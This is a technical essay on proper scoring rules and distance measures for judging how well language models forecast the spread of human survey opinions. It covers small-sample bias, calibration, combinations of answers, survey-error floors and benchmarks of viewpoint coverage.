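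Such incentives matter most once developers use a metric to train or select models. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) make this point about metrics for grading text in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. Statisticians have studied the problem since the 1950s, at first to evaluate weather forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast against one answer

A scoring rule computes a penalty from a probability forecast and one observed outcome. A weather service that forecasts a 70% chance of rain gets one penalty if it rains and another if it stays dry. In an opinion survey, the forecast is the model distribution, Q, and the outcome is one respondent's answer, y. Let S(Q, P) be the average penalty for forecasting Q when people's answers follow P. The rule is proper if

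S(P, P) ≤ S(Q, P) for every P and Q.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

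The two best-known rules are the ones that *When Synthetic Users Fail* used to test predictions for individuals. In symbols, they are:

- **Log score, or log-loss:** −log Q(y), where Q(y) is the forecast's probability for the actual answer.
- **Brier score:** Σ [Q(i) − 1(i = y)]², where 1(i = y) is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for every other option.

Both are strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They write scores as rewards to maximise, so their signs are the reverse of those here.

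A quick check shows the rules at work. Suppose 70% of people answer "yes". With base-2 logarithms, the expected log score of an honest 70% forecast is

0.7 × (−log 0.7) + 0.3 × (−log 0.3) = 0.881 bits.

Suppose 70% of people give one of two answers, and a forecast is scored against the answer of a randomly chosen person. Under the log score, measured in bits, the expected penalty is 0.881 for a forecast of 70%, 0.922 for 80% and 0.912 for 60%. Under the Brier score, summed over both answers, it is 0.42 for a forecast of 70% and 0.44 for either alternative. Overstating or understating the majority therefore raises the expected penalty under both rules.

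A simpler penalty is 1 − Q(y), the probability that the forecast gave to answers the person did not choose. The honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecast that everyone will say "yes" has a penalty of 0 for 70% of people and 1 for the rest, which averages 0.30, so the dishonest forecast scores better. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the reward version of this rule, the linear score, isn't proper "despite its intuitive appeal". The penalty equals the total variation distance between the model and a single respondent, if we treat that person's answer as a distribution with all its probability on one option.

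Accuracy, the most common measure in the studies that Libovický reviewed, is proper but not strictly proper. It penalises a model only when its top answer differs from the person's. Forecasts of 51% "yes" and 99% "yes" therefore get the same score, so a model gains nothing by exaggerating the split or by estimating it correctly.

Developers also normally use the log score to train language models on text. At each step, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the log score became standard because it is the only strictly proper rule that uses just the probability of the observed outcome. Developers therefore don't have to compute a score over every possible text. But the distribution that minimises this penalty is that of the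 training text, which may differ greatly from the distribution of people's opinions.

The log score uses only the probability of the chosen answer, which is less of an advantage on a survey question with a handful of options. Suppose two models each give 0.5 to the option a person chose, but one puts the rest on a single other option while the other splits it evenly between two. Their log scores are equal, but their Brier scores are 0.5 and 0.375, because the Brier score also depends on how a model distributes the remaining probability.

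The theory applies to language models whether or not they have beliefs. It is often explained in terms of a rule that rewards a forecaster for honestly stating private beliefs, but *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) notes that the same inequality applies to any statistical model, whose expected score is best exactly when its distribution equals that of the data.

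### From single answers to a distance

Averaging the log score over a population gives a familiar quantity. We can split the expected penalty in two by adding and subtracting Σ P(i) × log P(i):

−Σ P(i) × log Q(i) = −Σ P(i) × log P(i) + Σ P(i) × log [P(i) / Q(i)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of people's answers, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Therefore

expected log-loss = H(P) + KL(P||Q).

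With a 70–30 split and an 80% forecast, this is 0.881 + 0.041 = 0.922 bits, the figure found above.

The entropy is the same for every model, so the model with the lower average log-loss also has the lower KL(P||Q). The identity also holds exactly within a sample if P is the sample's shares, and it holds with survey weights if both calculations use the same ones. A researcher could therefore score respondents one by one, without tabulating percentages, and get the same ranking of models as with KL(P||Q).

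Raw log-losses are harder to compare across questions. A perfect forecast averages 0.881 bits on a question that splits 70–30 but 0.286 bits on one that splits 95–5, so a score of 0.881 is perfect on the first question and poor on the second. Subtracting each question's entropy gives a perfect model a score of zero on every question.

The same subtraction works for any proper rule and gives its score divergence, the extra expected penalty for forecasting Q when the truth is P:

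d(P, Q) = S(Q, P) − S(P, P).

The difference in expected score between forecasting Q and forecasting the true distribution P is KL(P||Q) for the log score and Σ [P(i) − Q(i)]² for the Brier score. In the example, Q differs from P by 0.1 on each of the two answers, so the Brier difference is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which matches the expected scores of 0.44 and 0.42.

Scoring people one by one has an advantage when a model makes different forecasts for different people, because it penalises group errors that cancel out across the population. In the earlier example of two equal groups in which 80% and 20% favour an option, a model that reverses the two figures and one that forecasts 50% for everyone both match the overall population exactly. Their average log-losses are 1.92 bits and 1 bit, compared with 0.72 bits for correct group forecasts.

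Gneiting and Raftery also prove which scoring rules can be proper. With two options, the result can be shown on a graph of the lowest expected penalty that any forecast could achieve at each true share p. For the Brier score, this curve is a dome with height 2p(1 − p). The expected penalty of any one forecast q is a straight line on the same graph, because it is an average weighted by p and 1 − p. The line for q = 0.8 touches the dome at p = 0.8 and lies above it elsewhere, so 0.8 is the best forecast exactly when the true share is 0.8. At p = 0.7, the line is at 0.44 and the dome is at 0.42, and the gap of 0.02 is the score divergence.

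For the improper penalty 1 − Q(y), the lowest achievable values form a tent instead, with height p up to 0.5 and 1 − p after that. The lines for forecasts of 0 and 1 run along the sides of the tent. The line for a forecast of 0.7 touches the tent only at the top, where p = 0.5, and lies above it at p = 0.7. An honest forecast therefore minimizes the expected penalty only when people are unanimous or evenly split.

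### Measuring a model against a sample

Climate scientists also have to compare a simulated distribution with a limited number of observations. In *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (2013), Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl compared yearly maximum temperatures in Europe from 15 climate models with reconstructions of past weather. The data covered 1961 to 1990, so each location had only 30 yearly values.

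They asked which distances would favour the true distribution on average when researchers can only measure against such a sample. In survey terms, let P̂ be the shares in a random sample of k people. A distance is k-proper if

E[d(P̂, P)] ≤ E[d(P̂, Q)] for every P and Q,

where E is the average over all the samples that researchers might have drawn. If the inequality fails, some inaccurate model has a better expected result than a perfect one.

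Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that every score divergence is k-proper for every k. The proof begins with the definition, using the sample's shares in place of the population's:

d(P̂, Q) = S(Q, P̂) − S(P̂, P̂).

The first term is the average of k individual penalties. Each respondent's answer follows P, so each penalty has an expected value of S(Q, P), and so does their average. The second term varies from sample to sample but doesn't depend on the model. The expected divergence is therefore S(Q, P) minus a constant, and because the rule is proper, it is lowest when Q = P. This holds for any sample size. It also holds if respondents aren't independent, for example because some live in the same household, as long as each one's answer follows P.

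A score divergence splits into an average over people and a term that is the same for every model. Total variation and Wasserstein distance don't split this way because they take absolute values after averaging people's answers.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues give an example in which the Wasserstein distance favors a wrong forecast over the true distribution. Suppose the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and researchers observe a single value. The true distribution has an expected distance of 1/3 from that value, while a forecast that puts everything on 0.5 has an expected distance of 1/4. In simulations, a forecast of k evenly spaced points still scored better than the true distribution for samples of up to 25 observations. They conclude that the measure encourages simulations with too little spread.

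They found the same flaw in the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares:

Hellinger distance = √(½ × Σ [√P(i) − √Q(i)]²).

When the true share is 25% and the sample has one observation, the honest forecast of 25% has an expected distance of 0.451, while a forecast of 10% has a lower one, 0.377. The 10% forecast also scored better in simulations with 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations.

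These are cases of a more general result. Total variation, Hellinger distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence belong to a large family called f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratios of their probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel report that Kullback–Leibler is the only f-divergence that corresponds to a proper scoring rule. This also rules out Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is another f-divergence.

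Gneiting and Raftery also cite an older test by the statistician Leonard Savage, which is easier to apply when a question has two options. If a score divergence is symmetric, it must be a linear function of (p − q)², where p and q are the two shares of "yes", so equal gaps must give equal divergences. The Jensen–Shannon divergence fails this test because it is 0.007 bits between 50% and 60% but 0.052 bits between 90% and 100%. Total variation also fails because it equals the gap rather than its square.

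### Which direction of Kullback–Leibler divergence is proper

The formula for Kullback–Leibler divergence in Thorarinsdottir and colleagues' paper has its arguments the wrong way round. They write F for the forecast and G for the observed distribution, and print Σ f(i) × log [f(i) / g(i)]. In the notation used here, that is KL(Q||P). They describe it as the score divergence of the log score, but their own definition gives the opposite direction:

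S(Q, P) − S(P, P) = −Σ P(i) × log Q(i) + Σ P(i) × log P(i) = KL(P||Q).

Gneiting and Raftery give the correct version, with the true distribution first, as do Waghmare and Ziegel. The mistake is only in the formula for this example, so it doesn't affect the theorem.

The printed formula causes problems when applied to a sample, because KL(Q||P̂) is infinite whenever the model gives some probability to an answer that nobody in the sample chose. Even if people in the population disagree, everyone in a finite sample might happen to give the same answer. The expected value is therefore infinite for every forecast when the population has any disagreement, including the honest forecast, so the measure can't rank forecasts.

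Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this direction in their census experiment. Their data covered about 3.2 million people, so answer options that nobody chose were unlikely to be a problem, and sampling error doesn't explain their results. The same formula would be a bad choice for a survey of 30 people, where an option could easily go unchosen by chance.

### How much exaggeration pays

The table below uses the earlier example of a population in which 70% say "yes". It gives each measure's expected value when the researcher compares each of five forecasts with the answer of one randomly chosen person. The lowest value in each row marks the best forecast by that measure.

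| Measure | 50% | 70% (true) | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 | **0.30** |
| Hellinger distance | 0.541 | 0.485 | 0.450 | 0.407 | **0.300** |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.558 | 0.499 | 0.464 | 0.421 | **0.300** |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, bits | 0.311 | 0.266 | **0.259** | 0.264 | 0.300 |
| Brier score | 0.50 | **0.42** | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
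| Log score, bits | 1.00 | **0.881** | 0.922 | 1.103 | infinite |

When there are two options one unit apart, Wasserstein distance equals total variation, so the first row covers both. Jensen–Shannon divergence rewards moderate exaggeration, and the best forecast is about 82%. Its square root, which GlobalOpinionQA uses, rewards the most extreme forecast available.

Real studies ask more than one person each question. With k respondents and two options, total variation is the absolute gap between the forecast and the sample share. The median minimises the average absolute gap, so the best forecast is the median of the sample share's distribution. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) prove this for the Wasserstein distance in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*. For example, with six respondents and a true share of 60%, the best forecast is two thirds.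 With five respondents and a true share of 90%, it is 100%. In that second case, the expected distance is 0.118 for the honest forecast of 90% and 0.100 for a forecast of 100%.

A small minority can therefore disappear from the best forecast altogether. If a share m of the population holds a view, the chance that nobody in a sample of k people holds it is (1 − m)^k. When that chance is above one half, the median sample share is zero. This happens whenever

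m < 1 − 0.5^(1/k).

| People per question | A minority below this share is best given zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 20.6% |
| 5 | 12.9% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 30 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% |

The Brier score avoids this because the mean, not the median, minimises the average squared gap, and the mean of the sample shares equals the true share at any sample size.

On longer scales, Wasserstein distance can reward a forecast of an opinion that few people hold. Suppose 40% of people agree with a statement, 20% are neutral and 40% disagree. If forecasts are scored against one randomly chosen respondent, a forecast that matches these percentages has an expected distance of 0.96. A forecast that everyone is neutral scores 0.80, because it is never more than one step from the respondent's answer. That is the lowest expected distance possible, even though the forecast describes a polarised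 population as unanimous.

Squaring the cumulative gaps, instead of taking their absolute values, gives the Cramér distance. It is the score divergence of the ranked probability score, so it is k-proper, and it still takes account of the order of the options. Bellemare and colleagues compared it with the Wasserstein distance by training a neural network to predict the year of a song's release, between 1922 and 2011. Training with the Cramér distance produced better predictions, even when they judged the results by Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance's flaw was at its worst in this test because each song had only one correct year to learn from.

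### When samples are small enough to matter

For a national poll, the effect is negligible. With two options and k respondents, the best forecast under total variation is within 1/k of the true share, which is less than 0.03 percentage points for Pew's 3,488 respondents. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call a distance asymptotically proper if the advantage of a wrong forecast disappears as the sample grows, and Wasserstein and Hellinger both meet this condition. They still recommend measures that are proper at any sample size, because researchers can't easily tell whether a given sample is large enough.

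Even with a sample of 30, the incentive to misreport is weak. If 2% of people hold a view, the honest forecast has an expected total variation distance of 0.0218, and a forecast of zero has one of 0.0200. That difference would hardly affect a comparison between models that are off by 20 or 30 percentage points. Most of the models tested on Russo and colleagues' moral dilemmas, which had about 32 judgements each, were that far off.

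Samples can be much smaller when people label text. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* collected 100 labels per item on whether one sentence follows from another, which is enough to keep the problem small. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested how many people's labels a model needs to learn from. Three labels per item gave the model 81% of the improvement in Kullback–Leibler divergence that the full set gave, but only 51% of the improvement in how closely its entropy followed people's from item to item. Small samples are therefore particularly poor at showing how much people disagree, which a measure of pluralism is supposed to capture.

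Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem. If each of 10,000 questions has three respondents, the average score will be very precise, but it will still favour the exaggerated forecasts. The bias depends on the number of respondents behind each human distribution, which falls quickly when researchers divide a survey by country, age and education.

When a model makes a separate forecast for each respondent, each forecast is scored against a single answer, however large the survey is. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 14 models this way in *Probable but Not Valid*. The models received profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and forecast each person's answers to 68 questions, giving a probability for every point on a rating scale. Total variation would have rewarded putting all the probability on one answer. The study instead used two strictly proper rules, the ranked probability score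 and the log score, and found that every model did worse than a forecast using the answer frequencies of other employees.

A model's average log score would be infinite if anyone chose an answer to which the model had assigned zero probability, so every forecast was mixed with 1% of the uniform distribution. On a five-point scale, an option with no probability then gets 0.002, and the penalty if someone chooses it is large but finite, at about 9 bits. This adjustment makes the best forecast to submit slightly more extreme than the truth. It is about 70.5% for an answer that 70% of people give, and zero for one that fewer than 0.2% give.

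Too few replies from the model cause a similar problem, even for a proper rule. Suppose researchers know that exactly 70% of people say "yes", but they ask the model each question only once and treat its reply as its whole distribution. A model that says "yes" 70% of the time has an expected Brier divergence of 0.42, while one that always says "yes" scores better, at 0.18. The first model matches the public exactly, but a single reply puts all the probability on one answer, and 30% of the time that is the minority answer. With three replies per question, its expected divergence falls to 0.14, below the other model's 0.18. Waghmare and Ziegel give a correction for a family of rules that includes the Brier score. The correction subtracts a term based on how much pairs of replies differ, so it needs at least two replies.

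The square root of the Brier divergence is symmetric, bounded and a true metric, so researchers can use a proper rule without giving up these advantages of the Jensen–Shannon distance. But they should average the squared values before taking the root. If they take the root for each question, the score is no longer proper, because with two options the root is total variation multiplied by √2.

### What propriety doesn't guarantee

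Propriety only says which forecast should come first. Most comparisons are between models that are all wrong, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank these differently even with unlimited data. The three models from the earlier example show this. The public's shares are 60% "agree", 30% "neutral" and 10% "disagree", and these are the score divergences:

| Model | Shares | KL from P to Q, bits | Brier | Cramér |
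|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40%, 50%, 10% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| C | 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| D | 70%, 30%, 0% | infinite | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Model D is the worst by the log score's divergence and the best by the other two. Although all three measures are proper, choosing among them still requires deciding which errors matter.

Gneiting and Raftery describe a result that helps with this decision when there are two options. Suppose each user of a forecast acts if the probability is above some threshold. A charity might prepare for protests if it thinks at least 5% of residents oppose a plan, while a campaign might spend money only where it expects 50% support. Every proper rule corresponds to a way of weighting these thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, whereas the log score gives more weight to thresholds closer to 0% or 100%. The log score therefore suits users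 who need to know whether a rare opinion exists at all, and the Brier score suits those with no particular threshold in mind. Shao and colleagues note that critics of the log score object to this same sensitivity, because a tiny change in a very small probability can change the penalty enormously.

An improper distance can rank models the same way as a proper score. With two options, the Brier divergence is twice the square of the total variation distance, so the two measures rank models identically on any single question if researchers know P exactly. They can disagree on an average over several questions, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Published rankings based on total variation and large polls are not wrong merely because the distance is improper, and most of the problems with entropy, elicitation and hidden group differences would remain if researchers used the Brier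 score instead.

A study can also start with a proper rule and end up with improper scores. Gneiting and Raftery warn, for example, that rescaling scores against a baseline generally has this effect.

The most important limit of a proper scoring rule is that it rewards only accurate forecasts of people's answers, so it doesn't solve the problem in Wagner and Abend's flat-Earth example. The model that always says "round" has an infinite KL(P||Q) because it gives zero probability to answers that a fifth of people gave. The model that says "flat" twice as often as people do has a divergence of only 0.05 bits. This ranking is right for predicting the survey, but not for judging what a chatbot tells its users.

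Weighting errors differently can't fix this. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a proper rule can be asymmetric, so a researcher could penalise errors towards cruelty more heavily than equal errors towards kindness. But every strictly proper rule gives its best expected score to the public's own distribution. If 10% of people approve of cruelty to prisoners, a model that approves 10% of the time will have a better expected score than one that never does. A researcher who thinks the second model is better has to score models against something other than the survey's answers.

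## What would a better evaluation measure?

A strictly proper score measures only how well a model forecasts people's answers. Evaluators should therefore begin by stating the claim they are testing, as both D'Ecclesiis et al. and Wu and Bodhwani recommend. On Pew's question about AI, a developer might claim that a model can forecast the 53–38–9 split, that its replies vary as Americans' answers do, or that its reply is useful to people who disagree about AI.

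| Claim | What to collect from the model | What to collect from people | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| It forecasts opinion | Stated probabilities | Answers from respondents held back for testing | Proper scores, compared with baselines |
| It behaves like a population | Many separate replies | Complete questionnaires, some of them repeated | Proper scores for combinations of answers, checks on minorities |
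| It serves people with different views | Free-text replies | The views people hold, and whether they feel represented | Coverage and validity of viewpoints |

Researchers have already tried many of these measures separately. Putting them together is a proposal.

### Forecasting people's answers

To test forecasting, a researcher scores the model's probabilities against individual people whose answers were not used to build the baselines. *When Synthetic Users Fail* did this with log-loss and the Brier score. Some of the questions should also be unpublished or newer than the model, so that it cannot have memorised their results.

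Neither of those scores takes account of the order of the answers. The ranked probability score does:

RPS = Σ [F_Q(i) − 1(y ≤ i)]².

F_Q(i) is the total probability that the forecast gives to option i and all the options before it, and y is the person's answer. The term 1(y ≤ i) is 1 if that answer is option i or an earlier one, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every option except the last.

Suppose the options are "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", and a person agrees. A forecast of 50%, 40% and 10% has cumulative probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, so its penalty is (0.5 − 1)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.26. A forecast of 50%, 10% and 40% has a penalty of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, because it puts more probability at the wrong end of the scale. The log score gives both forecasts 1 bit, and the Brier score gives both 0.42.

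A penalty of 0.41 means little without a comparison. A skill score provides one:

skill = 1 − (model's average penalty / baseline's average penalty).

A model that does as well as the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. On the World Values Survey, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.80 and the demographic lookup had one of 0.71, so the model's skill was about −13%.

Researchers should report skill against the uniform, marginal and demographic baselines together. The marginal and demographic baselines require people's answers to the same question, but a simple method can provide a baseline even for a new question. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three language models with methods that predict missing answers from how similar the questions are in meaning. The language models didn't always do better. The test covered only English questions in a narrow field, but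 it shows that a model can beat the uniform baseline by exploiting little more than similar wording.

Researchers should also publish the difference between the model's average score and the baseline's, because dividing a proper score by a baseline can make it improper, while subtracting a fixed baseline does not.

### Separating knowledge from hedging

A skill score doesn't show why a model did badly. It may know little about people, or it may know a lot and state it too confidently. Weather forecasters separate these faults by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

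Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate calibration error and resolution, a researcher groups people for whom the model made the same forecast. Calibration error is the squared gap between that forecast and the share of the group that gave each answer. Resolution is the squared gap between the group's shares and those of the whole population. Both are averaged over people. Uncertainty is the penalty for always forecasting the population's shares, and it is the same for every model.

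Take again the two equal groups in which 80% and 20% of people say "yes". The uncertainty is 0.50, and four forecasts give these results:

| Forecast for the two groups | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.045 | 0.18 | 0.365 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 1.04 |

All four match the population's 50%. The first is perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is zero because it makes the same prediction for everyone. The third exaggerates a real difference. The fourth reverses the groups, which affects only the calibration error, so high resolution is a good sign only when the calibration error is small.

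The split also deals with the temperature problem. Raising the temperature changes every forecast, but people who had different forecasts before still have different ones afterward. The groups in the calculation stay the same, and so does the resolution. A reported increase in resolution therefore can't come from raising the temperature alone.

For opinion surveys this is a proposal, although *When Synthetic Users Fail* has released the data and code needed to try it. Researchers should do the calculation within each question, or a model will get a higher resolution score just for predicting that some answers are popular with everyone. Real forecasts also take many slightly different values, so researchers have to put similar ones together. Groups of only a few people make both calibration error and resolution look larger than they are.

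No model can predict individuals perfectly, because people don't always repeat their answers. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) used 68 questions that people had answered twice. People gave the same answer both times 82% of the time on average, while a language model predicted their answers with 76% accuracy. The model tended to be less accurate on questions that people answered less consistently.

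The limit on predictive accuracy can be higher than 82%, the rate at which a person repeats their own answer. Someone who says "yes" nine times out of ten, independently each time, gives the same answer twice in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, but a forecaster who always predicts "yes" for that person is right 90% of the time.

### Combinations of answers

The scores so far treat one question at a time, so they miss which opinions go together. The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery describe, compares complete questionnaires:

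energy score = E|X − y| − ½ × E|X − X′|.

Here y is a real person's set of answers, and X and X′ are two simulated people drawn independently. The first term is the average distance from a simulated person to the real one. The second rewards variety among the simulated people. Without it, a model could score best by giving every simulated person the same middling answers.

In the earlier example of life satisfaction and happiness, Model E made the two answers independent and Model F made them always agree, yet both matched the public on each question. If the distance between two people is 1 when they differ on one question and √2 when they differ on both, the expected energy score is 0.386 for the true combinations, 0.398 for F and 0.409 for E.

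This result depends heavily on the choice of distance. If a researcher counts the questions on which two people differ, so that the distance is 2 when they differ on both, all three scores are equal and the error again can't be detected from them. Even with a distance of √2, the penalty for E is only 6% above the minimum, so detecting the difference requires many respondents.

A kernel score works the same way but starts from a measure of similarity (the kernel), which lets the researcher decide which similarities should count. If the similarity is 1 when two people give the same pair of answers and 0 otherwise, the penalty for E rises to 12% above the minimum. On a long questionnaire, hardly any two people give identical answers throughout, so the similarity should fall gradually as their answers diverge.

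These scores are proposals for opinion surveys. Bang and colleagues took the more direct approach of comparing tables of correlations, but random answers can make the tables match better. They therefore varied how random each type of persona was and compared the correlation errors at the level of randomness where its answers were 90% as consistent over time as people's. Personas with lasting individual differences had the lowest error in all six combinations of model and survey.

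### Allowing for error in the survey

Human shares are estimates, so even a perfect model will be some distance from them. Researchers usually find out how far by splitting the respondents at random into two halves and measuring the distance between the halves. They call the result a floor.

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) split the respondents in narrow groups, each defined by two characteristics, into halves and compared them. The halves differed by an average total variation distance of 0.134. A model at a distance of 0.15 from such a group would therefore be doing very well, but the same distance from a large national sample would be a real error.

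The distance between two halves of the group is about twice the distance between a perfect forecast and the full group. Halving the number of people increases the distance by a factor of √2, and having sampling error on both sides of the comparison increases it by another √2. This distance is a fair floor when the model's output also has sampling error. Bang and colleagues drew one answer from each persona, which produced a simulated sample with its own sampling error, so they were right to compare it with a human sample of equal size. A model that states percentages has no sampling error and should be able to get a smaller distance.

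In the intersectional study, for example, estimates built from broader groups in one half of the data were 0.106 away from the narrow groups in the other half. This is below the floor of 0.134 because broader groups contain more people, which makes the estimates less noisy. A perfect forecast would have scored about 0.134/√2 = 0.095.

Sample size can also change how good the best model looks. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė obtained a human ceiling of about 0.83 on their composite score by comparing 53 employees with the others, which makes the best model's 0.81 look nearly perfect. But the models simulated 100 people, and real answers from 100 employees scored 0.89. That figure is somewhat inflated because those 100 employees were also part of the comparison sample.

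Sampling error affects comparisons between societies as well. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) split each society's respondents in two and kept only the variation that both halves shared. About a fifth of the apparent variation between societies was noise, and even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.90 with the survey's averages.

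With total variation, subtracting the floor from a model's distance gives only a rough correction, because the absolute values of real errors and random errors don't simply add up. With the squared gaps of the Brier divergence they do:

expected divergence from a sample = true divergence + Σ P(i) × [1 − P(i)] / k,

where k is the number of respondents. If 70% of a group say "yes" and a model says 80%, the true divergence is 0.02. With 30 respondents, sampling error adds 0.014, so over 40% of the expected result is noise. A researcher can estimate the noise from the sample itself and subtract it.

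Survey weights reduce the amount of information in a sample. The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight. If 50 people have a weight of 3 and 50 have a weight of 1, the 100 respondents provide about as much information as 80 equally weighted respondents. To calculate an interval around a score, a researcher can repeatedly resample the respondents and score every model on the same samples. It's important to keep each person's answers together when resampling, since each person has answered many questions.

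### Testing for a match

An evaluation could also test whether the model's answers and people's answers could have come from the same distribution. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* used a permutation test. The researchers measured the gap between the two sets of answers, then repeatedly pooled the answers, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and measured the gap again. If very few of the random gaps were as large as the real one, they rejected the hypothesis that the distributions were equal. They also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative shares and so needs ordered answers.

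Significance tests avoid an arbitrary choice of what counts as a large distance, but their results depend heavily on sample size. With 100 answers each from the model and the public, and opinion evenly split, the shares answering yes must differ by more than about 14 percentage points before a standard test rejects a match at the 5% level. With 3,000 answers each, a difference of about 2.5 points is enough. A developer could therefore pass the test by sampling very few replies from the model.

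A better evaluation would set a tolerable error in advance, say 5 points, and require the whole confidence interval around the measured error to fall below it. A small sample then makes the test harder to pass. On an evenly split question, even a model that matched the sample exactly would need nearly 400 respondents to pass. Medical researchers use tests of this kind to show that two treatments are equivalent, but using them for simulated opinion is a proposal.

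### Behaviour, minorities and the worst-served group

To show that a model behaves like a population, an evaluation has to examine the model's replies to realistic prompts. The percentages the model states and the probabilities it assigns to multiple-choice answer letters don't show what it tells users.

Wu and Bodhwani want a check on less common answers reported alongside the overall distance. One simple proposal is to take every answer given by at least 10% of a group, divide the model's share by the human share, and report the lowest result. A value of 1 means that the model underrepresents none of these answers, and 0 means that it omits at least one. The 10% cutoff has to suit the sample size, because with 30 respondents there is about a one in five chance that nobody mentions a view held by 5% of the group.

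Averages over groups can also hide a failure, which is a reason to report the worst-served group separately. But the worst of many small groups will look bad by chance. With 20 groups of 30 people each and an evenly split yes–no question, a perfect forecast would typically miss the worst group's result by about 20 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, which moves the estimates for small groups towards those for larger ones, as long as researchers state the assumptions behind it.

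For a model that someone has asked to represent a group, Wu and Bodhwani compare its distance from the group before and after the request:

improvement = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers).

Suppose 60% of a group favour a policy, and a model favours it 50% of the time by default and 90% of the time when asked to answer as a member of the group. The model's answers have shifted in the right direction, but its error has grown from 0.10 to 0.30, so the improvement is −0.20. Questions on which groups barely differ are a useful extra test, because a faithful model's answers to them should barely change from group to group.

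### Viewpoints in free text

None of this shows whether a single reply is useful to people who disagree. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people directly in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 contested questions, and 1,208 Americans each answered three of them. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented their perspective.

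The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. A reply covered a view if the group that held it gave the reply an average rating of at least 4. Coverage is the share of views that a reply covers, and a model's score is its average coverage. On gun control there were six views. A reply that covered only two of them, the most popular (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed view (held by 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights views by popularity and would give the same reply about 0.66.

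The average score was 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted. Covering only one view per question would have scored 0.169, so the replies represented several views. But covering only the largest group's view each time would have given a weighted score of 0.524, which only DeepSeek V3 beat. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view may disagree about whether a reply represents it, which makes large groups harder to satisfy.

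Human ratings are expensive, so the study also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict them on the 15 political questions. It reports a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but that figure comes from replacing one model's human ratings at a time and keeping those of the other seven. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores alone, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh in the human ranking to first. The predicted ratings therefore aren't yet a safe substitute for human ones.

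A reply that lists every imaginable opinion will probably score high on coverage, because the list is likely to include the views people really hold. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the views in a reply that people really hold. If people hold six views and a reply presents five, of which three are real, its coverage is 50% and its validity is 60%.

*DOCKET* (2026) measures both for comments on proposed US regulations, under the names recall and precision. Its results depend on how finely the researchers divide views. Twelve real comments contained about 80 ways of framing an issue, while one generated comment contained about 15. If each generated framing matched only one real framing, coverage couldn't exceed 19%. But the researchers also grouped the 80 framings into 13 broader ones, and 15 framings could in principle cover all 13.

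One solution is to measure how much another set of human comments would cover. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a study of book reviews that compared model outputs with equally large, held-out samples of human reviews. This applies the split-half floor to text. The paper itself compares model outputs with individual human responses, so it doesn't have to define categories first.

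*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PLURALEVAL, a framework that breaks people's free-form answers into separate claims and checks how many a model's reply covers. Replies covered fewer of the claims when the user revealed a belief. Ordinary survey tests miss this sycophancy, so an evaluation should measure coverage both with and without a stated opinion.

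A better evaluation would also identify which views are missing. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, sorted the climate change solutions in 92,800 model replies into 48 topics and tracked which became more or less common after post-training. They compared the models with their versions before post-training, not with people, so the method can show that a topic has become less common but not that the public cares about it.

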